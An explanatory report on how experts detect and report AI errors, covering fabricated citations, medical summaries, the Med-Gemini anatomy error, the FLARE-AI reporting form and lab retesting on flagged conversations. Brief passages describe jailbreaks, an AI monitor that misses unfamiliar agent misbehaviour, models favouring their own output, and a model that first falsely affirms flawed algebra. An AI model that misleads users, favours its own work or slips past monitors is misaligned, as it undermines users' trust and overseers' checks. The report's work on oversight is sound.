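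Existing counts are weak evidence of which countries have the most errors. On 10 October 2026, the United States had 1,492 of the 2,184 cases (68%) in Charlotin's database. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. A separate search of Canadian decisions, reported by Law360 Canada, found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026.

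### Errors that no single reader can see

Some errors would escape even an attentive specialist who read one answer at a time. Zhao and colleagues estimated the number of invented references in scientific papers without knowing which ones were invented. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to real titles. A few references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how much the failure rate had risen since language models came into wide use. From this increase, they estimated that four collections of papers would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

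Most of the affected papers contained only a few fabricated references, so readers who came across one could easily have taken it for a slip by the author. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a separate audit in The Lancet, which found a fabricated reference in one in every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in every 277 in early 2026. The audit doesn't attribute every case to AI, since some may come from deliberate fraud.

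The invented references were also slightly biased. The real scientists they named had already published 68.8% more than those in comparable real references. They also named men more often, about 91% of the time instead of 84%, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. By the statistical standard used for the complaint rates, detecting this gender difference would take about 420 references of each kind, so a reviewer with one paper and two fake references could not see it.

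Zhao and colleagues found signs of the same preference for prominent authors among the real references in these papers. Those references are all correct, so a fact-checker would pass them and miss the bias.

Omissions are also hard to catch because, while a reader can look up a false statement, they have to know what belongs in an answer to see that something is missing. One AI Overview described skin reactions to radiotherapy as redness, which Radiotherapy UK says is true only of white patients. The liver summaries didn't warn that somebody with serious liver disease can have normal results. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI drafts of clinical notes often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted. A doctor who was in the room might notice the omission, but a colleague who reads only the note can't.

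Long agent tasks combine these problems, because an AI agent may take hundreds of steps and then give its user a short summary. If each of 200 steps has a 0.5% chance of a mistake that nobody notices, the chance of at least one is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. An agent may correct some of its own mistakes, and others won't matter. But when the final result looks good, few people will read all 200 steps to find the rest. For example, the change in how Claude Code worked became clear only from an analysis of thousands of session logs.

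Outsiders can find such faults only if they have many outputs to compare. Papers and court decisions are public, so Zhao and Charlotin could find the faults themselves. Only the lab or a large customer has the records of private chats and most agent tasks.

### Do unchecked fields matter less?

Perhaps few people rely on a model in the subjects where nobody checks it, so its errors there do little damage. This is probably true of the date of a medieval charter, since few people ask about it and a wrong answer rarely hurts anyone.

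OpenAI has reported billions of health messages a week, and outside doctors will see almost none of them. Search Engine Journal also cites an analysis in which 44.1% of medical queries brought up one of Google's AI summaries, more than twice the overall rate.

In court, too, people rely on AI when they have no professional to check it. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of 100 British entries to people or companies without a lawyer, and 18 to lawyers. People representing themselves made up 59% of the American part of Charlotin's database in October. Neither figure is an error rate, and Lee's collection includes suspected cases.

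In both fields, people often turn to a chatbot because they can't get or afford an expert. Without one, they are more likely to rely on the answer and less likely to learn that it is wrong. Liu and colleagues note that American courts think people without lawyers could gain the most from AI, and that these people are also the least able to detect an invented case.

None of this shows that the total harm is large. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered", and an imperfect answer may still be better than none for people who would otherwise get no help. In health, it is hard to know whether the harm is large. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI guidance harms somebody, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel to report it. The second claim is too strong if the feedback buttons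 in many chatbots count as a channel. But a patient who skips a follow-up appointment may not learn for months that the advice was bad, and is unlikely to return to the old chat and press thumbs-down.

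## Where can an expert report a model's error, and what happens next?

The neurologist Bryan Moore noticed an error by one of Google's medical models soon after the company published it and told the people responsible. More than a year later, the error was still in their paper.

Google introduced Med-Gemini in May 2024. The research paper included a report the model had written on a CT scan of a patient's head. The report described an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning tissue killed by a past stroke. The brain has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which carries blood to the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia. Doctors usually treat a problem in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery.

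Google presented the report as a success because Med-Gemini had mentioned damage that the original radiologist missed. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the paper had more than 50 authors and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them caught the mistake. Moore caught it after he saw the authors promoting the paper, then posted about it on LinkedIn and contacted them. Google employees told him it was a typo. The company changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without telling readers and did not change the paper.

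The edit corrected the anatomy but made the figure misleading, because Med-Gemini had not written "basal". Moore then criticised Google publicly, and the company restored the original word and added a caption in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024). The caption, which was still there in July 2026, states that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription that the model learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report is unchanged. The paper had no correction when The Verge's article appeared in August 2025, and it apparently still has none.

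Doctors disagreed with Google about how serious this was. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the American hospital group Providence, told The Verge, "Two letters, but it's a big deal." Google's explanation is a reason to take the error seriously, because a model that has learned a wrong word from its training data will probably write it again. Other models trained on similar radiology reports could make the same mistake.

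Moore caught the error early and the delay was in correcting it, although Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia* describes the error as so persuasive that "it took over a year to be caught". Incident databases make it easy to mistake a slow correction for slow detection. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* uses the date of the paper, 6 May 2024, and lists a single news report, from 4 August 2025. OECD's *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain Structure in Medical Paper* (2025) uses the date of the news report. Subtracting one date from the other gives an apparent detection lag of 455 days, but the true figure may be a few days or weeks. Calculating the detection lag or the correction lag requires the date of Moore's first message, which the AI Incident Database does not record.

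### Routes open today

A thumbs-down marks the exact answer but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Some products also let users add a comment, and OpenAI has a separate web form for reporting content. Security programmes have staff who check reports and reply to the sender, but these programmes generally don't cover wrong answers. Public issue trackers, such as those on GitHub, work best for programming tools. Other users can add evidence there, as they did after Stella Laurenzo's complaint about Claude Code, and anyone can see whether the company has answered.

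Many people use email or social media instead. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes some reports that are quietly emailed to a developer and never seen again, and others that are posted on social media as a kind of public shaming. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI reporting at MIT, says in the article that neither approach ensures a fix.

Moore's private messages led to an unannounced edit, and his public criticism led to an explanation. Patient Information Forum had a similar experience with the liver summaries, which Google removed only after a newspaper wrote about them. These cases may make private reports look less effective than they are, because successful ones rarely become news.

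Incident databases collect failures from many companies so that researchers can look for patterns. They can't change a model, and some are poorly suited to errors an expert has found privately. The AI Incident Database, for example, mainly gathers cases that have already appeared in the news.

### Twelve forms compared

For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The table shows eight of the 12.

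| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI, security form on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| Google, AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| Anthropic, security form on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies and researchers handle security flaws | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
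| ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI run by the non-profit MITRE | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Most of these forms are poorly suited to an error like Med-Gemini's. Of the four run for the labs, three accept only vulnerabilities and the fourth is for OpenAI's products. The AI Vulnerability Database might accept the error as a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. But the survey found that the database has no process for passing reports on to the companies affected, so Google might never see the report.

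The forms also often fail to collect information a developer needs. Claude, for example, comes in several models and versions, with or without extended reasoning, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product. A developer may need all these details to reproduce a fault. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the reporter to add the rest in a free-text box. Developers also want to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw, since that affects how urgently they must act, but only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center include this question.

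Longpre and colleagues learned from conversations that many AI researchers did not know these routes existed, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but they don't give a percentage. The researchers they talked to look for flaws in AI as part of their work, so a neurologist or a tenancy lawyer is presumably less likely to know where to send a report.

An expert who finds the same error in several models has to fill in several forms, often with nearly the same information. Many will probably stop after one. Researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so the other companies may never hear about the error.

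### How the single form works

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to replace this repetition with one form. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including labs, security bodies and child-safety groups. People who write reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and shows other questions only when relevant, for a total of 17 to 30.

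The form has eight steps, and the first one asks three questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve sexual abuse material showing children, whether real or synthetic?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the person to specialist authorities, because even sending the evidence could be illegal. The other two answers determine whether the form treats the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Med-Gemini's error had not harmed any known patient and was of little use to an attacker, so it would presumably count as a hazard.

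Moore would next name the model and its version, choosing "unknown" if he wasn't sure. He could leave contact details or stay anonymous. He would say what kinds of harm the error might cause before describing it, because an early version of the form had put the description first and given reporters less guidance. He would rate the severity separately for one person and for society. Academics had pointed out that a problem such as flattery can seem minor in one conversation but be serious across millions.

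He could also attach the scan report, explain how to reproduce the error and say whether he planned to publish it. An optional field takes a session identifier, which a lab can use to find the original conversation in its records. Such identifiers could have helped Anthropic in August 2025, when engineers needed to know which servers had produced the bad answers.

At the end, the form turns the answers into a file that software can read. The reporter can download it without sending it to anyone, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, the form suggests the relevant recipients. It can also convert the report into formats that some recipients already use, so their staff don't have to re-enter it.

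Longpre and colleagues worked on the design with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the CERT Coordination Center, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the OECD and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several have committed to connecting their own systems to the form, and it can reach other organisations through their official email addresses. An organisation that agrees to receive reports has not necessarily agreed to answer them or fix anything.

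Nobody has yet published evidence that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. In early trials, security researchers used it to report real flaws they had already found. They identified confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. The researchers were used to writing reports, so the trials are weak evidence of how a busy doctor would manage.

### The 2025 proposals

The form grew out of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper that compared AI reporting unfavourably with software security. Longpre and Appel summarise the paper's three proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

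Every report should identify the system, give the time, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and name any policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also say how often it occurs. The wording of a question can matter a great deal. The Verge describes how Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, gave MedGemma, a later Google model, an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. The model found the problem when she included the patient's age and gender, but described a normal chest when she asked only what it saw. A developer who received a report without her exact question might include the age and gender, get the right answer and close the report.

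Companies' reporting programmes should cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and accept anonymous reports. Companies should also promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith. Some companies' terms prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of those phrases could cover ordinary research.

A doctor who asks a chatbot one question and reports the answer faces little risk under such terms. But to show how often an error occurs, she might have to ask the question a few hundred times with slight variations, probably using a script. The results would make her report more useful, but she could lose her account for collecting them.

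A new **coordination centre** would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected, including companies that build products on someone else's model. It would set a date for making each flaw public and consider requests for more time. According to Stanford HAI, it would also keep a public record of known flaws and what developers have done about them.

The centre would be most useful for errors that several models share. For example, if radiology transcripts often contain "basilar" for "basal", one report could reach every company that trains on them. FLARE-AI now does some of this by sending reports to many recipients. But it doesn't store the reports centrally, and it has no staff to negotiate publication dates or press a developer for an answer.

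### Objections to broader reporting

Triage is the most practical problem, because easier reporting brings in more false and duplicate reports. AI can produce both in large numbers, as it has for the curl project. Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI warned that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. They suggested using software that recognises similar reports even when the wording differs.

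Better forms help staff sort reports by subject and seriousness, but they can't establish whether a report is true. A form that sends one report to many companies can add to the work of checking. If a false report takes half an hour to check and ten labs each check it separately, they spend five hours in total. A coordination centre could check it once and tell all ten. To do this for medicine, law and history, though, the centre would need specialists in each field and money to pay them.

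Publishing a fault before the company has fixed it can help attackers, so Longpre and Appel would delay publication of sensitive flaws. A central collection of unfixed faults would also be an attractive target for theft, a risk that FLARE-AI reduces by not storing reports. These concerns matter much less when the fault is a wrong answer. If a search summary gives the wrong range for a liver test, publishing the error doesn't help attackers, and patients who learn of it can ask a doctor. A long delay before publishing such errors mostly protects the company.

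Legal protection might also shield people who are looking for ways to cause harm. HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, has written terms that try to prevent this. Researchers must work solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and must avoid harming anyone. The terms do not protect extortion, for example. Researchers should ask in advance about borderline cases. If a company and a researcher disagree about whether the work was in good faith, neither can decide alone, and they have to look to common practice in the field.

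Someone can still claim good faith until there is evidence against it. But a company's promise not to take legal action covers only that company, so a prosecutor can still bring a case. The promise also doesn't require the company to fix what the researcher finds.

### What has changed since the proposals

Outside researchers used to have little protection. According to Stanford HAI, a review of seven leading AI developers found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws.

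In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that this does not necessarily apply to all AI research. For instance, someone who measures how often a chatbot invents legal cases may not be looking for a security flaw.

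HackerOne (2026) announced protection for AI research on 20 January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. The protection covers tests for a model's unintended outputs and attempts to get around its safeguards. The terms cite the 2025 paper among the recommendations they follow, so at least one of the three proposals has directly influenced practice.

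Companies must opt in to this protection, whereas HackerOne turns on its older one for security research by default in new programmes. Adopting the newer protection also doesn't change which faults a programme accepts, so a lab could promise not to sue someone for finding wrong answers and still give them nowhere to report those answers. It is unclear how many leading labs have adopted it. OpenAI takes security reports through Bugcrowd and Google runs its own site, so Anthropic, which uses HackerOne, is the most obvious candidate of the three.

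CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI chooses testers for its network through an application process, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic tells researchers in its disclosure policy to do only what is needed to prove a vulnerability exists, and to notify the company before revealing it. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

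The labs have done more about security and safety, for example through OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, than about ordinary errors. None of these changes guarantees that someone qualified will read a historian's or pharmacist's report of a wrong answer and reply.

### What labs must report to governments

Some laws require AI companies to report serious failures, mostly ones far worse than a wrong answer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

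The California law counts an event as a critical safety incident if, for example, a developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and must come from one of a few listed causes, such as help with making a biological weapon. Bad medical advice is not a listed cause, so it does not qualify as a catastrophic risk even if many patients follow it.

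New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "serious incident", which includes a death or serious harm to a person's health. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices, must report one within 15 days, or sooner in the most serious cases. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

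A wrong answer could qualify under the European definition if it led to serious harm. But the company would first have to learn that somebody was hurt and that its model had contributed, which even the patient may not know. If an expert spots the mistake before it harms anyone, there is usually no incident to report. Med-Gemini's invented anatomy appeared in a research paper and is not known to have hurt any patient, so it would not have met any of these definitions.

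FLARE-AI does not close this gap, because Longpre and colleagues designed it to coordinate reports, not to meet legal duties. Some of the organisations that receive its reports can still forward them to the authorities. California's law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but a pharmacist who has found a wrong drug dose would normally have to use the lab's feedback form.

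## How can a lab turn reports into tests and fixes?

Suppose that the pharmacist fills in the form anyway. A customer with a cold has told her that he takes two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, the usual maximum for an adult. He asked a chatbot whether he could add a cold and flu remedy, and it said yes. Many of these remedies also contain paracetamol, so he could take an overdose, which can damage the liver. The case is made up, but a lab would need roughly these steps to deal with a real one:

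| Step | What labs are known to do |
|---|---|
| Collect the conversation with permission | OpenAI collects conversations that users flag and removes identifying details |
| Merge duplicates | OpenAI groups similar failures of its coding agents; for expert reports this is a proposal |
| Reproduce the error | OpenAI does this for attacks on its safeguards, and labs do it for regressions |
| Ask a specialist to judge it | OpenAI's physicians review health answers; sending them outsiders' reports is a proposal |
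| Write variants that test the same weakness | A proposal for factual errors |
| Fix the cause | Labs have fixed regressions, and Google has removed particular answers |
| Retest on every later model | OpenAI retests new models on flagged conversations |
| Answer the reporter | Normal in bug bounties, a proposal for wrong answers |

Labs may do more of this than they have made public.

### From one report to a test

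The lab needs the whole conversation, because the customer may have mentioned his tablets several messages earlier. The pharmacist can't give permission on his behalf, so he must share the conversation himself, or she can retype the question and report the answer she gets. The form should ask separately whether the lab may show the conversation to an outside specialist and keep it as a test.

Removing personal details can damage the evidence. The right answer may depend on the customer's age or weight, which could also help to identify him. OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document about the model's safety tests, that its own process for removing such details caused false alarms about invented facts. A fact could look invented if the process deleted the passage it came from.

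Other people may have reported the same error with different brand names. OpenAI's staff dealt with a similar problem by grouping suspicious transcripts from coding agents according to the user's situation and what the model did wrong. After human review, the groups covered 86.4% of the flags. The same approach would group the pharmacist's report with others in which someone already taking the maximum dose asked about a second product. If there are 40 such reports, the lab can use one specialist's verdict to answer all 40 people.

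Next, the lab asks the model the same question many times, because one good answer is not enough to close a report. If the model gives the bad answer 30% of the time, the lab has a 17% chance of missing it in five attempts. If the model gives the bad answer 5% of the time, the lab needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar routine for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, reduce the problem and test again.

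A second pharmacist then decides whether the answer was wrong and writes down what a right answer must contain. A simple "no" would also be wrong, because some cold remedies contain no paracetamol. The lab also needs a rule for answers that are partly wrong. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) shows a user asking whether some algebra looks right. The model replies that the algebra is correct, then finds that the solution fails, locates the mistake and solves the equation properly. OpenAI rightly presents this as the better of two models' answers, but it still begins with a false statement.

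The lab can now write perhaps 40 variants of the original question. Some use acetaminophen, the American name for paracetamol, and others name a brand or use another language. A few ask about remedies without paracetamol, so that a model that answers "no" for every cold remedy doesn't pass. If the model now answers the original question correctly but still fails 22 variants, compared with 24 before the fix, the lab has corrected one answer without fixing the weakness.

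The right fix depends on the cause. If a misleading web page produced the answer, the lab can change how the system chooses its sources. Adding an instruction is quick but can have side effects, as Anthropic found when its instruction to write less made Claude's code worse. Retraining takes longer and could disturb other answers. After any change, the lab should rerun its ordinary tests as well as the 40 variants. It should also keep the variants for testing later models, because a later change can bring an old error back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company already tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

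Finally, the lab tells the pharmacist whether it agreed and what it changed. This takes little work, because the specialist has already written down the reasons. A rejected report deserves a fuller reply, since the pharmacist may have evidence that the specialist lacked.

### OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations

OpenAI provides the clearest public example of a lab reusing reports as a test. It has a new model answer ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, after removing identifying details. The table combines results from the system cards and launch posts, the latter including *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) and the GPT-5.4 announcement.

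| Date in 2026 | New model | Compared with | Result on flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | "Prior models" | Hallucinations down 22.5% with web search, 9.6% without |
| March | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, responses 18% less likely to contain an error |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims "23% more likely to be factually correct", responses with an error 3% less common |
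| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors, and significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors, and significantly fewer repeats of the flagged error |

The number of claims in a response makes a large difference to these results. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 made more claims per response than GPT-5.4, so more accurate claims barely reduced the share of responses with an error. If its claims were 23% less likely to be false, it must have made roughly a quarter more of them, since $0.77\times1.26\approx0.97$. (Taken literally, "23% more likely to be factually correct" would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were correct. OpenAI probably meant that false claims became 23% less likely.)

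GPT-5.5 Instant's answers, by contrast, use roughly 30% fewer words than its predecessor's, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant*. If the 37.3% is a reduction in the number of false claims, and the model also makes 30% fewer claims, then the share of its claims that are false has fallen by only about 10%, because $0.627/0.70\approx0.90$. Users would still see fewer false statements, which is an improvement unless the shorter answer leaves out something they need, such as a warning about paracetamol.

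None of these figures measures how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI expects error rates to be much higher on flagged conversations than in ordinary use. For comparison, Aigazine reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking made at least one major error in 5.8% of responses to prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a figure that is easy to confuse with these, a rate of 4.2% for the model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test appears to measure false claims about the model's own abilities. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found that the company changed Astra's figure to 2% on launch day and had restored it to 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact setup.

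Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Forlini that the system card didn't even give the number of test items. The number matters because, by the standard used earlier for complaint rates, a lab needs about 970 items per model to tell a rate of 4.2% from one of 2%. With 100 items, those two rates would differ by about two wrong answers.

It is unclear whether Anthropic or Google reuses flagged conversations in the same way. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests for factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations".

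### Why flagged prompts favour the new model

Suppose two models each get 10% of prompts wrong, independently of each other. Out of 10,000 prompts, the old model gets 1,000 wrong, and users flag them all. The new model gets 10% of those wrong, or 100. The lab could announce a 90% reduction in errors, although each model gets 1,000 of the full 10,000 prompts wrong. If people had used the new model first and flagged its errors, the old one would look 90% better.

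OpenAI describes this effect for its jailbreak tests. It expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI's warning about flagged conversations is only about how high the error rates are.

The bias in OpenAI's comparisons may be much smaller than in the example. The flagged conversations come from users of "prior models", possibly several, so the model used for comparison may have made only some of the flagged errors. If it made none, this bias disappears.

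OpenAI's other results also give some reason to doubt that the bias is large. A large bias would tend to make the gain larger on flagged conversations than on other questions. But GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims on a separate set of high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine and law, a bigger improvement than the 37.3% on flagged conversations. GPT-5.3 Instant also improved more on the high-stakes set, by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without. The flagged conversations may be unusually hard for every model, though, which could hide the bias.

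The bias is probably strongest when the lab counts repeats of the flagged error. Any new model is likely to make fewer of another model's particular mistakes, and it may make different ones instead. That could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol repeated far fewer of the flagged errors but made only slightly fewer errors overall. But the results would look the same if OpenAI had fixed the reported errors and little else.

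### Making the comparison fairer

The simplest fix is to run the old model on the flagged prompts again, since models don't always repeat their mistakes. How much this helps depends on why the model made the mistake. In the table, both models still get 10% of all prompts wrong.

| Why the old model erred | Its errors when run again | New model's errors | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 10% | 10% | None |
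| Partly chance, partly weak subjects | 32.5% | 10% | 69% |
| It always fails on these prompts | 100% | 10% | 90% |

In the middle row, the old model errs 55% of the time on its weak subjects, which make up a tenth of all prompts, and 5% of the time on the rest. The new model has just as many weak subjects, but different ones. Rerunning the old model removes the bias that comes from bad luck but not the bias that comes from its weak subjects.

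A random sample of conversations avoids the problem, because nobody chose the prompts for causing errors. OpenAI already uses one to look for disallowed content and misaligned behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it sampled past conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow such use, and had both models write a new final answer to each. It then compared GPT-5.5's new answers with the originals to see how realistic the simulation was. Between the new and original answers, the rate of disallowed content typically differed by a factor of 1.2, and the rate of misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.5.

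The same method could measure factual errors, but specialists would have to check the responses. To detect a drop in the share of responses with errors from 5.8% to 5%, a lab would need about 12,500 responses from each of the two models. At 15 minutes per response, checking all 25,000 would take about 6,250 hours.

If engineers train a model on flagged prompts, it may learn those answers without getting better at the subject. To check for this, the lab can keep half the reports away from the engineers and test on those. It should put all reports of the same underlying error in the same half, because if 20 of the 40 paracetamol reports are used for training, the model will have seen the answer to the other 20. OpenAI took a similar precaution in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that had not produced any of the training data. Holding out reports doesn't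 remove the selection bias, though, because users flagged those reports for the old model's errors too.

Once people are using both models, the lab can remove most of that bias by testing each model on the other's flagged prompts. Write $O$ for an error by the old model and $N$ for one by the new model. Then

$$\frac{P(N\mid O)}{P(O\mid N)}=\frac{P(N\cap O)/P(O)}{P(N\cap O)/P(N)}=\frac{P(N)}{P(O)}.$$

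Suppose the new model errs on 12% of the prompts where users flagged the old model's mistakes, and the old model errs on 15% of the prompts where users flagged the new model's. The new model's overall error rate is then $0.12/0.15=80\%$ of the old one's. The models' errors don't have to be independent, but both models must receive similar questions, and users must be equally likely to flag either model's mistakes. If the new model writes more convincingly, users will flag fewer of its mistakes. The comparison also covers only errors that people notice.

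A lab also has to keep its test the same if it wants to track progress across several models. GPT-5.4's 18% reduction in errors and GPT-5.5's 3% reduction combine to a total of about 20% only if both comparisons used the same conversations and the same grading. OpenAI changed its simulation so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts against what happened. Mistakes in setting up a test can also make its scores wrong. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical tests, after finding that it had configured the tests wrongly, and recorded the correction in a public change log.

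### Finding enough specialists

For common subjects, a lab can pay people to judge reports. At $150 an hour and 15 minutes per report, judging 1,000 merged reports a week would cost about $2 million a year, which is little for a large lab. Paying by the hour also gives people no reason to call every answer wrong. But money won't help much if the few people who understand a theorem are all busy.

Public credit may attract academics, who can list it among their achievements. Humanity's Last Exam offered its question writers co-authorship as well as prize money, and received contributions from nearly 1,000 people. Many of their answers were wrong, so credit can attract many experts without making them careful. Giving credit would also require a public list of confirmed errors, which a lab may not want to keep.

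Giving people free or early access costs the lab little and reaches people who use the model for real work. Nearly 200 early-access partners sent OpenAI feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release. However, it tends to recruit people who already like the product, and partners who hope to get the next model early have a reason to soften their criticism. The launch post for OpenAI's Astra quotes several companies that had tried the model, and all of them were pleased with it.

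Standing panels, such as OpenAI's network of physicians, can respond quickly and learn to apply the same rules, but they have few experts in each specialty, and the lab chooses their members.

Professional bodies can find specialists a lab doesn't know and vouch for their competence, much as the Patient Information Forum drew on health charities for its report on Google's summaries. Charities can't be expected to do this work unpaid forever, so a useful partnership would pay specialists for their time and commit the lab to reply by a fixed date.

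A lab probably needs both a panel and professional bodies. Any pharmacist on a panel could settle the paracetamol report in minutes, but a report about British treatment for a rare eye cancer would need one of the few people who know the current guidelines.

### AI as the first checker

Specialists won't have time to read every report, particularly now that people can write them with AI. A model could read them first, ask for missing details, merge duplicates, rerun the question that produced the reported error and suggest a specialist. People can easily check most of that work. It is riskier to let a model decide whether the reporter is right.

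OpenAI has published measurements of a similar system, in which an AI monitor rates transcripts of coding agents from 0 to 4 by how serious the misbehaviour is. People mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4. The monitor classified 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as level 3, ten times each. It rated them level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time (about 205 of 210 classifications). On 63 borderline cases, the figure was 69%.

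The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this by removing the description of one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. The monitor rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at level 3, where people would normally see them. OpenAI is adding stages to pick out unusual cases at lower levels. A first checker for expert reports could easily have the same weakness, although this test used transcripts instead of reports. That would matter because the most useful reports are often about errors that the lab hasn't thought of.

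Automatic graders also raise false alarms. GPT-5.5 scored low on avoiding hateful content and seemed to have become worse at it, but OpenAI found that the low score came from requests that involved translating hateful text, which its rules allow.

A model may also favour its own answers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model choosing between the chatbot's answer and the pharmacist's correction could make the same mistake. To reduce this bias, the lab can use another company's model and hide which text came from a person, though models from different companies may share the same false belief. Strong models are often right when they disagree with experts, so a checker that always sided with the model could score well on an ordinary set of reports. To catch this bias,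 the lab should also test the checker on cases where the expert is known to be right.

A lab shouldn't let AI reject reports without any human check. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reports are correct, and an AI checker passes on 90% of the correct reports and 20% of the false ones. Specialists then receive 410 reports instead of 1,000, including 270 correct ones. The checker rejects the other 590, including 30 correct ones. If specialists also read a random tenth of the rejected reports, they have 59 more to read and should find about three of those 30. Those three would show that the checker is rejecting correct reports, and may reveal what kind it tends to miss.
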